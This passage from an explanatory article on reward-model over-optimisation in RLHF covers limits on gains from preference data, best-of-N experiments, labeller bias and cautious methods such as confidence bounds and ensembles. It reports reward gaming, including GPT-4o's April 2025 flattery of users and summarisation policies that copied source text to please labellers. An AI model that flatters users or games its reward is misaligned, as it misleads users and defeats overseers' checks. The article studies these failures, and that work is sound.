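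which is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Its smallest value is σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

The two limits look alike because both describe the best of m Gaussian draws, which is about σ√(2·log m) above average when m is large. A budget of K nats allows roughly e^K draws, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2pM usable draws.

Counting responses gives a far tighter limit than counting bits. Marklund and colleagues point out that a proxy can contain no more information about people's preferences than the data used to build it. Ten thousand answers carry at most 10,000 bits, or 6,931 nats. With 6,931 nats as the budget, the first limit would allow a gain of 118σ. Counting responses lowers the limit to 3.3σ when p = 0.01.

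### What the limit means in numbers

In the table, p = 0.01. The third column shows the KL budget at which the two limits are equal, and the last column gives the best-of-N search that uses that budget.

| Comparisons | Limit on the gain | Matching KL budget | Matching N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 3.0 nats | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.3σ | 5.3 nats | 545 |
| 100,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats | 5,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 nats | 54,000 |

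Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 1.2σ. A gain of 5σ would take at least 13 million comparisons, and 6σ at least 3.3 billion. So many are needed because only about one response in 3.5 million is at least 5σ above average, and under independence nobody can recognise such a response without comparing it.

The limit is also somewhat too high. Ten thousand comparisons cover about 200 usable responses, and the best of 200 Gaussian draws averages 2.7σ, not 3.3σ. Reaching even 2.7σ requires the comparisons to identify the best of the 200, which they do not do if each response appears in only one comparison.

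### A design that comes near the limit

Aouad and colleagues describe a way to choose the pairs and use the answers, to show that the formula has the right shape. The designer picks about √(2M) responses and has people compare every pair of them. If the answers contain no errors, they give a complete ranking. When a prompt arrives, the policy finds the ranked responses that the prompt admits, draws at most e^K of them at random and returns the highest-ranked. Choosing one of s responses instead of drawing one at random uses at most log s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. For budgets below log 2, it draws two responses and favours the better one only slightly.

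This design gains at least a constant times

σ · √( min(K, log(p√(2M))) ),

provided that p√(2M) is at least 4. The logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. With p fixed and a large enough KL budget, the design therefore reaches about 71% of the upper limit as M grows.

The gain falls well short of the limit at realistic sizes. Suppose a fraction p = 0.01 of the ranked responses are usable for a given prompt. A million comparisons rank 1,414 responses, so about 14 are usable, and the best of 14 draws averages 1.7σ, compared with the limit of 4.5σ. With 10,000 comparisons, only 141 responses are ranked and one or two are usable, so the gain is about 0.3σ. At this value of p, meeting the condition that p√(2M) be at least 4 requires at least 80,000 comparisons.

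The proof also uses a convenient reference policy that nearly always picks from the ranked responses. A real language model spreads its output over far more texts. If only one in 1,000 of its outputs were among the ranked responses, a policy that always picked from the ranked ones would already be 6.9 nats from the reference before it selected among them.

Noise in the answers does not change the square-root-logarithmic growth, but it makes the proven constants much weaker. Suppose readers choose the better of two responses 73% of the time when it is better by 1σ. The proof's allowance for choosing the wrong response because of noise then drops below 0.1σ only at about 10⁷⁸ comparisons. The real loss is far smaller. Comparing every pair among 1,414 responses gives each response 1,413 comparisons, enough to measure its win rate to within about 1.3 percentage points.

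### Matching the KL budget to the data

In practice, K should grow in proportion to log(pM). A much smaller K leaves information from the comparisons unused, while a much larger K moves the policy further from the reference without raising the true reward. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify the same number of extra nats whether a team starts with 1,000 comparisons or 100,000.

The theorem does not determine that number. If we set K equal to the data term in the upper limit, each tenfold increase in M adds 2.3 nats to K and multiplies N, the number of best-of-N draws, by ten. If we do the same with the design's guarantee, each tenfold increase adds half as many nats and multiplies N by about 3.2. For a million comparisons with p = 0.01, the first calculation gives N = 54,000 and the second gives N = 37.

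Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a third answer from a different direction. They take a reward model as given and measure its error, ε, as the root mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's responses. They then bound how far best-of-N falls short of a better policy. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most

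C/N + √N · ε,

where C is smaller when the reference policy already produces the better policy's responses fairly often. The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. The sum is smallest when N is of order (C/ε)^(2/3). If ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/M, the best N grows like the cube root of M, or by a factor of about 2.2 for every tenfold increase in data.

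In all three calculations, the KL budget grows with the logarithm of M, but the rates differ by a factor of three. The starting point is also uncertain, because nobody can measure p for a real language model, and changing it from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the matching budget by about 2.3 nats. A team could use the logarithmic form to extrapolate from a stopping point measured on a smaller data set, but it would have to measure the rate as well.

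### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues also trained real reward models on different amounts of data. They took 1,000 training prompts from LMArena, about a third of which concerned coding. For each prompt, a language model with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 responses, which the researchers grouped into 300 pairs. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied all the labels. The researchers then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

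To test a proxy, they used it for best-of-N on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They tried values of N up to 8,192, or 8.0 nats, and recorded the highest average gold score. They then repeated the test without training a policy, using an idealised form of KL-penalised reinforcement learning that reweights the same 8,192 responses by e^(βr), where r is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of optimisation.

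For each proxy size, the researchers fitted a curve of the form a + b·f(M) to the peak scores of ten reward models. The results below are for the smallest proxy under best-of-N. R² is the share of variation in peak scores that the curve explains.

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

These results clearly favour logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly separate √log M from log M, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two for this proxy. This is because log M only doubles between M = 600 and M = 300,000, and over such a short range √log M is almost linear in log M. If the two curves met at both ends of the range, they would differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, the test did favour √log M.

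The choice of curve matters more for predictions beyond the measured range. For a dataset a thousand times as large as the largest in the experiment, the √log M curve predicts a further rise about 85% as large as the one already measured, and the log M curve predicts one about 111% as large.

In a second set of runs, the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them, close to the rate at which people disagreed with each other in Dubois and colleagues' data. The √log M curve still fitted fairly well, with R² between 0.95 and 0.96 for the two smaller proxies, but log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest one. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more data is needed to average out the label noise before the predicted pattern appears clearly.

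With error-free labels, a single smooth curve fitted the results well from 600 comparisons upwards. The experiment had no sharp threshold like the one Gao and colleagues found at about 2,000 comparisons. This may be because the newer proxies start with more useful features, although the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

The study's design limits what these fits can show. The researchers increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Larger data sets were therefore also more varied, and adding comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The constants a and b were free, so the fits test the shape of the curve but not the size of the gain that the theory predicts. No people took part in the study, and the researchers used gold scores to find each peak. A team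 relying on human judges could find the peak only by collecting many new judgments.

The gold scores were not exactly Gaussian either. They were skewed towards low values for all four prompts the researchers examined, on subjects from modal logic to railway recruitment exams. Logarithmic growth therefore does not seem to require exactly Gaussian rewards.

### Why scarce data alone gives a plateau

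In the proof, the proxy reward of a response is its average true reward given all the answers (the *posterior mean*). A response that nobody has compared gets μ, and one with a strong record gets more, but only as much as the evidence justifies.

With this proxy, more optimisation cannot lower the true reward on average. Each proxy reward is the best forecast of the true reward, so the average true reward equals the average proxy reward under any policy the optimiser chooses. A larger KL budget leaves every earlier policy available, so the highest achievable proxy reward cannot fall, and neither can the average true reward.

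Suppose, for example, that each response appears in exactly one comparison and the comparisons contain no errors. The winner of a pair averages 0.56σ above μ, and the loser the same amount below. If the reference policy produces winners half the time, always choosing a winner uses log 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL divergence and raises the mean true reward by 0.56σ. After that, every winner has the same posterior mean, so the true reward plateaus however large the KL budget.

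The true reward can fall only if the proxy is more confident than its data justify. In this example, fitting a separate maximum likelihood score to each response would give every winner an infinite score. A milder case is a reward model that scores some responses much less accurately than others. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99% of responses and 5 for the other 1%. The table shows the average true reward of the best-of-N winner, first using raw scores and then using scores converted to posterior means.

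| N | Raw scores | Posterior means |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

Both columns use the same measurements. With 1,000 draws, about ten candidates are badly measured, and one of them usually has the highest raw score. The posterior mean is 0.8 times the raw score for a reliably measured candidate and 1/26 of it for a badly measured one, so a badly measured candidate almost never has the highest posterior mean. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* also recommends using posterior means to choose among any uncertain alternatives.

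The guarantee holds on average over the reward functions possible under the prior. For a particular set of preferences, more optimisation can still lower the true reward by bad luck. If the prior is wrong, for example because it assigns average reward to unfamiliar responses when they are usually bad, the posterior mean is wrong too, and the true reward may fall even on average.

In the theoretical model, unfamiliar responses are average because the reference policy's probabilities are unrelated to reward. A trained language model produces good responses more often than bad ones, so its rare responses are likely to be worse than its common ones. A reward model that doesn't account for this will overrate the rare responses.

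Real reward models appear to be overconfident. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used an openly available reward model to choose among answers to reasoning questions. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79% and fell to 72% by N = 512, which is only 5.2 nats. On a harder and more varied set of questions, it fell from 17% to 2%. If the reward model's posterior means had been well calibrated, accuracy would have levelled off. Yu and colleagues reduced the decline by lowering the scores of unusual responses, a form of pessimism.

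The same distinction explains why some theorems predict a plateau and others a fall. Huang and colleagues consider the worst reward model with a given average error, which concentrates its errors in rare responses, and prove that the true reward can keep falling as N grows. Aouad and colleagues consider the best possible use of the data. A trained network is probably somewhere between these two cases.

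*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a model in which a judge scores several numerical predictions and a program favours the high-scoring ones. If the answer the judge scored highest was close enough to the truth, more samples always reduced the error. If it was substantially wrong, the error could grow once the number of samples passed an optimum. Selecting more strictly by score reduced the range of judges for which more samples always helped. The model does not give the number of comparisons needed to correct the judge.

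### When responses resemble one another

The limit on M depends on each response's reward being independent of the others, but real responses share features. Every test response in the experiment was new, so if rewards were independent, the comparisons would have given no gain. The theory fits the experiment only if a "response" in the theory stands for a type of answer that recurs across prompts, such as a worked example followed by a short summary. Nobody knows how many such types there are or how often each is usable.

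If the reward depends on a modest number of shared features, the logarithmic limit no longer applies. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian features and has a standard deviation of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. By a rough calculation, 10,000 random comparisons determine the weights well enough that the proxy reward has a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward. For any N, best-of-N then gains 0.99 times as much true reward as it would with a perfect reward model. Best-of-1,000,000 would gain 4.8σ, well above the 3.3σ limit for independent rewards with p = 0.01. Even 1,000 comparisons would give a correlation of about 0.88 and a gain of 4.3σ.

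With shared features, the number of comparisons determines what fraction of the possible gain the optimiser gets, and the gain has no fixed ceiling. The loss still grows as the optimiser searches more candidates. Yu and colleagues analyse a similar linear case and prove that, under fairly strong conditions, the candidate with the highest proxy reward falls short of the best of N candidates by an amount that grows at least as fast as √log N.

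The KL half of the bound still holds because its proof does not require independent rewards. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends a limit of this kind from the proxy reward to the true reward, lowering it to account for how much the proxy overestimates. Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that the gap between optimising the proxy and optimising the true reward can grow exponentially as the proxy's error increases or the KL penalty weakens. Neither work relates the proxy's error to the number of comparisons.

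Shared features also make it possible for optimisation to reduce true quality. A reward model that has learned a weighted sum of features gives its highest scores to the most extreme responses, whether or not the sum still predicts quality there, as happened with the straight-line model of summary length. A model that scores each response independently has no basis for giving an unfamiliar response a high score.

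## Errors that more comparisons do not remove

No number of comparisons would have corrected the straight-line model of summary length, because a straight line cannot fit a preference that rises and then falls. Two other kinds of error remain even with unlimited data. Readers may want different things, so no single score suits them all, or they may share a bias, such as being too easily impressed by length.

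### Sampling error and bias

*Sampling error* comes from having a limited number of answers. *Bias* is the error that would remain with an unlimited number. Suppose two summaries are equally good, but readers overrate the longer one by 0.3 logits. As comparisons accumulate, the fitted gap settles at 0.3 and not at 0. After n comparisons the sampling error is about 2/√n, and the typical total error is

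√(0.3² + 4/n).

With 44 comparisons, the two parts of the error are equal and the total is 0.43. With 4,400, the sampling error is only 0.03, but the total is still 0.30. The fitting program's standard error covers only sampling error, so a hundred times as much data makes the estimate look ten times as precise even though most of the error remains.

Held-out comparisons do not reveal the bias toward long summaries either, because the same readers supply the test answers. A second data set would not help, because it would have different chance errors but the same bias.

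### Cycles and context effects

In a 1969 experiment, the psychologist Amos Tversky repeatedly asked students to choose between two gambles from a series. Each gamble had slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, several students usually took the larger prize because the odds looked much the same. When choosing between the first gamble and the last, they usually took the better odds, so their preferences formed a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a similar explanation for cycles in preferences between AI responses: different attributes dominate different comparisons.

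However, Tversky had selected his eight main participants because their choices in a first session suggested this pattern. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant cycle in only one of the eight, so lasting cycles in one person's choices may be uncommon.

Choices also depend on what else is on offer. Marketing researchers have found that when people choose between products A and B, adding a third that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, can raise A's share. A model with one fixed score per option cannot represent this *attraction effect*. In a pairwise task, summaries a reader has just seen could have a similar influence.

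A group's preferences can form a cycle even when every member is consistent, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains using voting theory. Suppose 40% of readers rank three summaries in the order A, B, C, 30% in the order B, C, A, and 30% in the order C, A, B. The table shows the resulting preferences and the Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited comparisons, divided equally among the three pairs.

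| Pair | Readers' preference | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 53% |
| B over C | 70% | 53% |
| A over C | 40% | 57% |

The fitted model ranks A first, although 60% of readers prefer C to A. All its predictions are close to 50%, because preferences that form a cycle largely cancel out.

The best fit matches each option's expected wins to its actual wins, so it ranks options that face the same opponents by win rate. Voting theorists call this win rate the *Borda count*, and Heckel and colleagues estimated it by counting. Here A's win rate is 55%, B's is 50% and C's is 45%.

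These win rates depend on which opponents are in the data. Suppose someone adds a near-duplicate of C that readers like exactly as much. B beats both versions 70% of the time, so its win rate rises to 57%, while A's falls to 50%. The fit now puts B first, although 70% of readers still prefer A to B. If the preferences matched the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the duplicate would make no difference.

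Language models often write the same answer in several slightly different ways, so this problem can easily arise in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but the result depends on how the designer measures similarity.

A preference model with limited features can put two responses in the wrong order even when every reader agrees about them. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen with a weighted sum of features, even when the model is fitted to every reader's answer for every pair. The same weights have to serve all the comparisons, so the best overall fit may get a unanimous pair wrong to match the others more closely. Later work extended the result to richer families of reward model.

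### One score for a divided population

Suppose 60% of users mildly prefer summary A and 40% strongly prefer summary B. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the gap between the fitted scores converges to log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 in A's favour. The gap would converge to the same value if the minority's preference were a hundred times stronger, because each answer records only which summary a person prefers.

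Comparisons carry some information about the strength of preferences if people with mild preferences answer less consistently. In the next table, each group's answers are assumed to follow a separate Bradley-Terry model. A positive gap in the last two columns favours A.

| Majority's gap for A | Minority's gap for B | Choices for A | Fitted gap | Average gap over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
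| 1 | 5 | 44% | −0.24 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 53% | +0.12 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 53% | +0.11 | −2.8 |

In the last two rows, the fit favours A, although the average favours B. Doubling the strength of the minority's preference hardly changes the fit, because these users already choose B almost every time. After a million comparisons, the standard error of the fitted gap is 0.002, so A would appear to be the clear winner.

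An optimiser magnifies the small gap. Suppose a policy initially produces A and B equally often, and reinforcement learning maximises the fitted score with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05. For the second row, the policy that maximises this objective produces A more than ten times as often as B.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the service for most users but badly harms those who need the money.

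Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count whenever the model's input omits something that affects the answers, such as who is answering. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of the average utilities, even from unlimited comparisons. The fit still generally puts the options in the right order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Errors arise when some options divide people more than others do.

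Suppose each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they prefer one response to another with probability σ(η·gap), where the gap is the difference between their rewards for the two responses. A larger η means more consistent answers. Halpern and colleagues report that in the worst case, for large η, the best response has an average reward at least about η times that of the response with the highest fitted score. Any method that uses one comparison per person can lose a factor of at least about η/2, so a different fitting formula would not solve the problem.

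Whether strong preferences should count for more is a question of values. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, though critics say this rewards blandness. Liu and colleagues list other possible targets, including a separate score for each subgroup or person. Until someone chooses a target, "the true reward" has no single meaning for a divided population. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality cannot suit all 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week.

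### When readers misjudge in the same direction

Length bias is the best-measured example. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on small edits that improved summaries, it preferred the edits that shortened the summary only 62.6% of the time. People preferred them 76.4% of the time, and more comparisons might bring the model closer to that rate. But people may be biased towards longer summaries too, since they preferred the shortening edits less often than edits in general. Another possible explanation is that the shortening edits were smaller improvements.

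The optimised policies also owed some of their success to writing longer summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, people's preference for the policies' summaries over human-written ones fell by about five percentage points, though the larger policy still won about 65% of the time. The effect of length is not all error, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

An earlier OpenAI experiment had a worse error, because its summarisation policies mostly copied their source text. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the policies on up to 60,000 human choices of the best of four summaries. The policies copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for forum posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred the policies' summaries of forum posts to human-written ones 96% of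 the time, and they preferred a post's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time.

The copying did improve accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues judged 26 of 30 copied summaries of forum posts to be accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a policy trained to imitate human-written summaries. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Greater accuracy does not explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to good human summaries. The researchers suspected that some labellers worked quickly by checking mainly for copying, which is much easier than checking facts.

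Labellers matched the researchers' choices among four summaries only 46% of the time, while the researchers matched one another about 60% of the time. More data did not clearly help, as labellers preferred policies trained on 60,000 choices over those trained on 30,000 in 40% of comparisons for forum posts and 62% for news. These results are noisy because each policy came from a single training run. The labellers who supplied the training data also judged the results, so their approval could not show whether the summaries met the researchers' standards.

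A similar failure occurred in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, when OpenAI updated its main model, GPT-4o, in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

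OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users responded well. A larger trial would only have measured that response more precisely. Pairwise comparisons can have the same problem as thumbs-up ratings, because a person who enjoys agreement can choose the more agreeable of two answers.

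### Why gold-model experiments miss these errors

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the same gold model labelled the training pairs and scored the final responses. If it overrated long answers, a proxy that learned to do the same was correct by the experiment's definition. In the riddle example, the gold model scored a long-winded answer about potholes above "A sponge", and the experiment recorded this as an improvement.

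A single gold model gives each response one score, so its labels contain no cycles and no disagreement between groups. Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels at random, which makes the order of two responses harder to learn but does not consistently favour one kind of response.

Ziegler and colleagues ran an early experiment of this type alongside a test with people. The task was to continue a passage from a book in a positive, happy way. In place of a human labeller, a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews always picked the continuation it rated most positive. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices was enough to raise the classifier's rating almost as much as training on the rating directly. In 77% of comparisons, however, people preferred continuations from a policy trained on 5,000 human choices to those from a policy trained on the classifier's ratings.

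In gold-model experiments, the same model labels the pairs and judges the results, so these experiments show how well a method recovers the labeller's preferences, including its errors. A team that takes its stopping point from such an experiment assumes that its own labellers have no shared bias. An experimenter could test this assumption by using one model to label the pairs and a second model, without the first model's bias, to judge the results.

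### Better instructions

After the copying problem, Stiennon and colleagues began giving labellers detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and regularly telling them how they were doing. They also collected comparisons in large batches, because Ziegler and colleagues had found it hard to check quality while labels arrived continuously during training. In the new project, labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

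This remedy requires the researchers to know what a good answer is. Better instructions will not remove a mistake that they share with the labellers. Stiennon and colleagues add that researchers' judgments are probably the wrong standard for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave. They recommend including the affected groups in defining good behaviour and hiring labellers from those groups.

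### Combining expert and cheap comparisons

Expert judgments usually cost too much to collect in large numbers. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) ask when many cheap comparisons can reduce the number of expert ones needed. On their own, even an unlimited number of cheap comparisons would teach a model only the preferences of the raters who made them. Pooling them with the expert comparisons does little better, because the cheap ones outnumber the expert ones.

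Zhu and colleagues instead train in two stages. A policy first learns from the cheap comparisons. The designer then freezes most of the policy and uses the expert comparisons to train a small *adapter*, which changes how the policy responds to each type of prompt. Their example is a student doctor who sorts patients into the right groups but prescribes the wrong treatment for some groups. An experienced doctor can correct the prescriptions without teaching the student to recognise the groups.

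The proof that this saves expert comparisons relies on four conditions:

- Two prompts call for the same distribution of responses from the experts' ideal policy exactly when they do so from the cheap raters' ideal policy.
- Every distribution of responses that the experts want for some prompt is one that the cheap raters want for some prompt, though perhaps a different one.
- A small number of dimensions, D, is enough to describe all these distributions.
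- Prompts that get similar responses from the cheap raters' policy do not need very different ones from the experts' policy.

Under these conditions, the bound on the number of expert comparisons depends on D and not on the much larger number of dimensions needed to describe the prompts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 2^(D+2), which is 32 for three dimensions and about 4,100 for ten. A small D can therefore greatly reduce the bound. The bound also assumes that the first stage has learned its part perfectly.

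Zhu and colleagues think that medical students might meet these conditions but that crowd workers without medical training probably would not. Length bias and flattery can also violate the conditions. If cheap raters want padding on every prompt, their ideal policy never produces the concise responses that experts want, which violates the second condition. Flattery can violate the first. Suppose two users each ask whether they are right, and only one is. Cheap raters who enjoy agreement may want the same "yes" for both, while an expert would want the mistaken user corrected. The adapter cannot make that correction, because the cheap raters' policy groups the two prompts together.

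### Models that represent disagreement

The simplest extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives each rater a reliability β, so that the rater prefers one response to another with probability σ(β·gap), where gap is the difference between the responses' scores. Answers from careless raters then have less influence on the scores. A rater may be reliable about cooking and unreliable about law, and Liu and colleagues describe versions in which β depends on the type of prompt. Other models replace the shared scores. For example, *MiCRo* (2025) treats the population as a mixture of groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, and lets the groups' weights vary with the context.

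Such models need data that link several answers to the same person. Suppose A and B each win half of all comparisons. Everyone may be indifferent, or half the population may always choose A and the other half always B. One answer per person cannot distinguish these cases. If each person answers twice, indifferent people repeat their choice half the time, while people with a fixed preference always repeat it. In practice the second question should be different, since people may remember their first answer. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions on how preferences depend on features, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of preferences in the population.

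Without such links, a model can still estimate which responses divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to return a distribution of scores for each response. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a data set in which some labels indicate the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A distributional model that used the first percentile of each response's scores did so for 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without that cautious rule, the distributional model scored the harmful response higher for 32% of the prompts.

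*Nash learning from human feedback* does without scores and instead looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. For the three groups in the earlier example, that policy produces A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. This handles the cycle but does not account for the strength of preferences. If 60% of people always choose A over B, the policy always produces A, however much the other 40% dislike it.

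None of these models can detect a bias that all the raters share. If every rater overrates long answers, the scores that best fit the comparisons also overrate them, and every rater appears reliable.

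## Safeguards when no new comparisons can be collected

A team may have to optimise with the comparisons it already has, because its labelling budget has run out or someone else collected the data. It can't correct a bias that all the raters shared, but it can steer the optimiser away from options it has little evidence about. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proved that such caution can be necessary even when the preference model is exactly right and the data set is very large.

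### A single lucky answer

Their proof uses four options described by two features. The true reward is −1 times the first feature plus 0.1 times the second.

| Option | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

People compare A with B in all but one of n comparisons. These two options have the same value for the first feature, so the answers measure only the weight of the second. The only evidence about the first feature's weight is the one comparison of B with C.

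C is better than B by 1 unit, but B has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If B wins, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the first feature the largest positive weight the model allows. A policy that maximises the fitted score then chooses A or B and loses at least 1 unit of true reward compared with D. Further comparisons of A with B don't help, so the expected loss stays near 0.27 however large n becomes.

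The fit converges in the sense that its average error over the pairs in the data shrinks. With n = 10,000, only one pair in 10,000 depends on the first feature, so a large error in that feature's weight hardly changes the average. Held-out comparisons from the same source would almost never reveal the error.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao instead rank options by a *lower confidence bound*, which is the estimated score minus a multiple of its standard error. Suppose B has won its comparison with C, n is 10,000, and the multiple is two. If C's score is set to zero, D has an estimated score of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02, so its lower bound is 0.06. A and B have estimates of about 1.5 and 1.4, but one comparison leaves a standard error of at least 2, so their lower bounds are below −2. The cautious policy picks the option with the highest lower bound, which is D. Averaged over both possible answers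 to the B–C comparison, the true reward is about −0.17 for the policy that uses the fitted scores and 0.10 for the cautious one.

Caution reduces performance somewhat when data are scarce. With n = 100, D's score has a standard error of 0.2 and a lower bound of −0.3, so the policy selects C and loses 0.1.

### The coverage condition

For any number of features, let x be an option's features minus those of a chosen reference point. Let Σ be the average, over the comparisons, of zzᵀ, where z is the difference between the two options' features. The lower bound is then

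estimated score − b · √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x),

where b shrinks like √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons. The square root is large when x points in a direction in which the compared options seldom differed. In the example it is close to 1 for D and at least √n for A and B, which cancels the shrinking of b.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that, with high probability, the cautious policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

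√(d/n) · Λ,

where Λ is the same square root calculated for the best policy's average features. The coverage condition is that Λ stays bounded as the data grow. It concerns only the best policy, whereas a policy that maximises the fitted score needs every option it might choose to be well covered. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same Λ.

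If the comparisons included nothing like what the best policy would choose, Λ is huge and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. But the theorem also holds if any other policy replaces the best one, so the cautious policy does nearly as well as the best policy that the comparisons cover well.

The constant in the theorem's bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so the theorem can't be used to decide how many comparisons are needed. It also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. For other reward functions, the error bound contains a term that remains even with unlimited data, and the paper leaves open whether that term can be removed.

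### Uncertainty from a reward model's last layer

A neural reward model learns its features from data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply nearly the same formula to the outputs of the network's last layer, which serve as its features. If e is the list of these outputs for a response, the uncertainty is

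b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where M is the sum of eeᵀ over all the responses in the training data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. With 4,096 outputs, this takes about 17 million multiplications per response, a tiny fraction of the work of running a network with billions of parameters. A team can add it to a reward model that it has already trained.

In a test with known true rewards, the uncertainty tracked the gap between proxy and true reward. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, and its error bound includes an extra constant that the method omits.

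M also differs from Σ in that it adds up the features of single responses, while Σ uses the differences within pairs. This could matter if, for example, every pair matched two responses of equal length, because M would then wrongly indicate that the effect of length was well measured.

Zhang and colleagues apply the uncertainty to the policy as a whole. They look for the policy with the best average score, relative to a set of acceptable reference responses, under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. This is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately, because all responses must be scored with the same weights. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give either of two responses, whose scores depend on separate and equally uncertain features. Penalising each response by b gives an average penalty of b, whereas the penalty on the policy's average score is 0.71b.

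With the comparisons held fixed, this method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning and earlier uncertainty penalties in human-assisted evaluations on summarisation and chatbot data. The method cannot protect against a bad response whose last-layer outputs look like those of good ones.

### Ensembles of reward models

A more expensive way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same 46,000 pairs, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and

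mean − λ · variance,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement.

They then ran best-of-N up to N = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. All three combination rules raised the final gold score over the average for a single reward model, by up to about 30% with error-free labels and up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With noisy labels, optimising against the mean still led to over-optimisation, because one member's large overestimate can raise the mean, but optimising against the two cautious rules did not. These percentages somewhat overstate the benefit of ensembles because they compare results at the largest N. A team that stopped optimising against a single reward model when the gold score peaked would have had less to gain.

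Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five and noticeably better than ensembles of three. The ensembles helped at every data set size in the experiment, so their benefit added to that of more comparisons.

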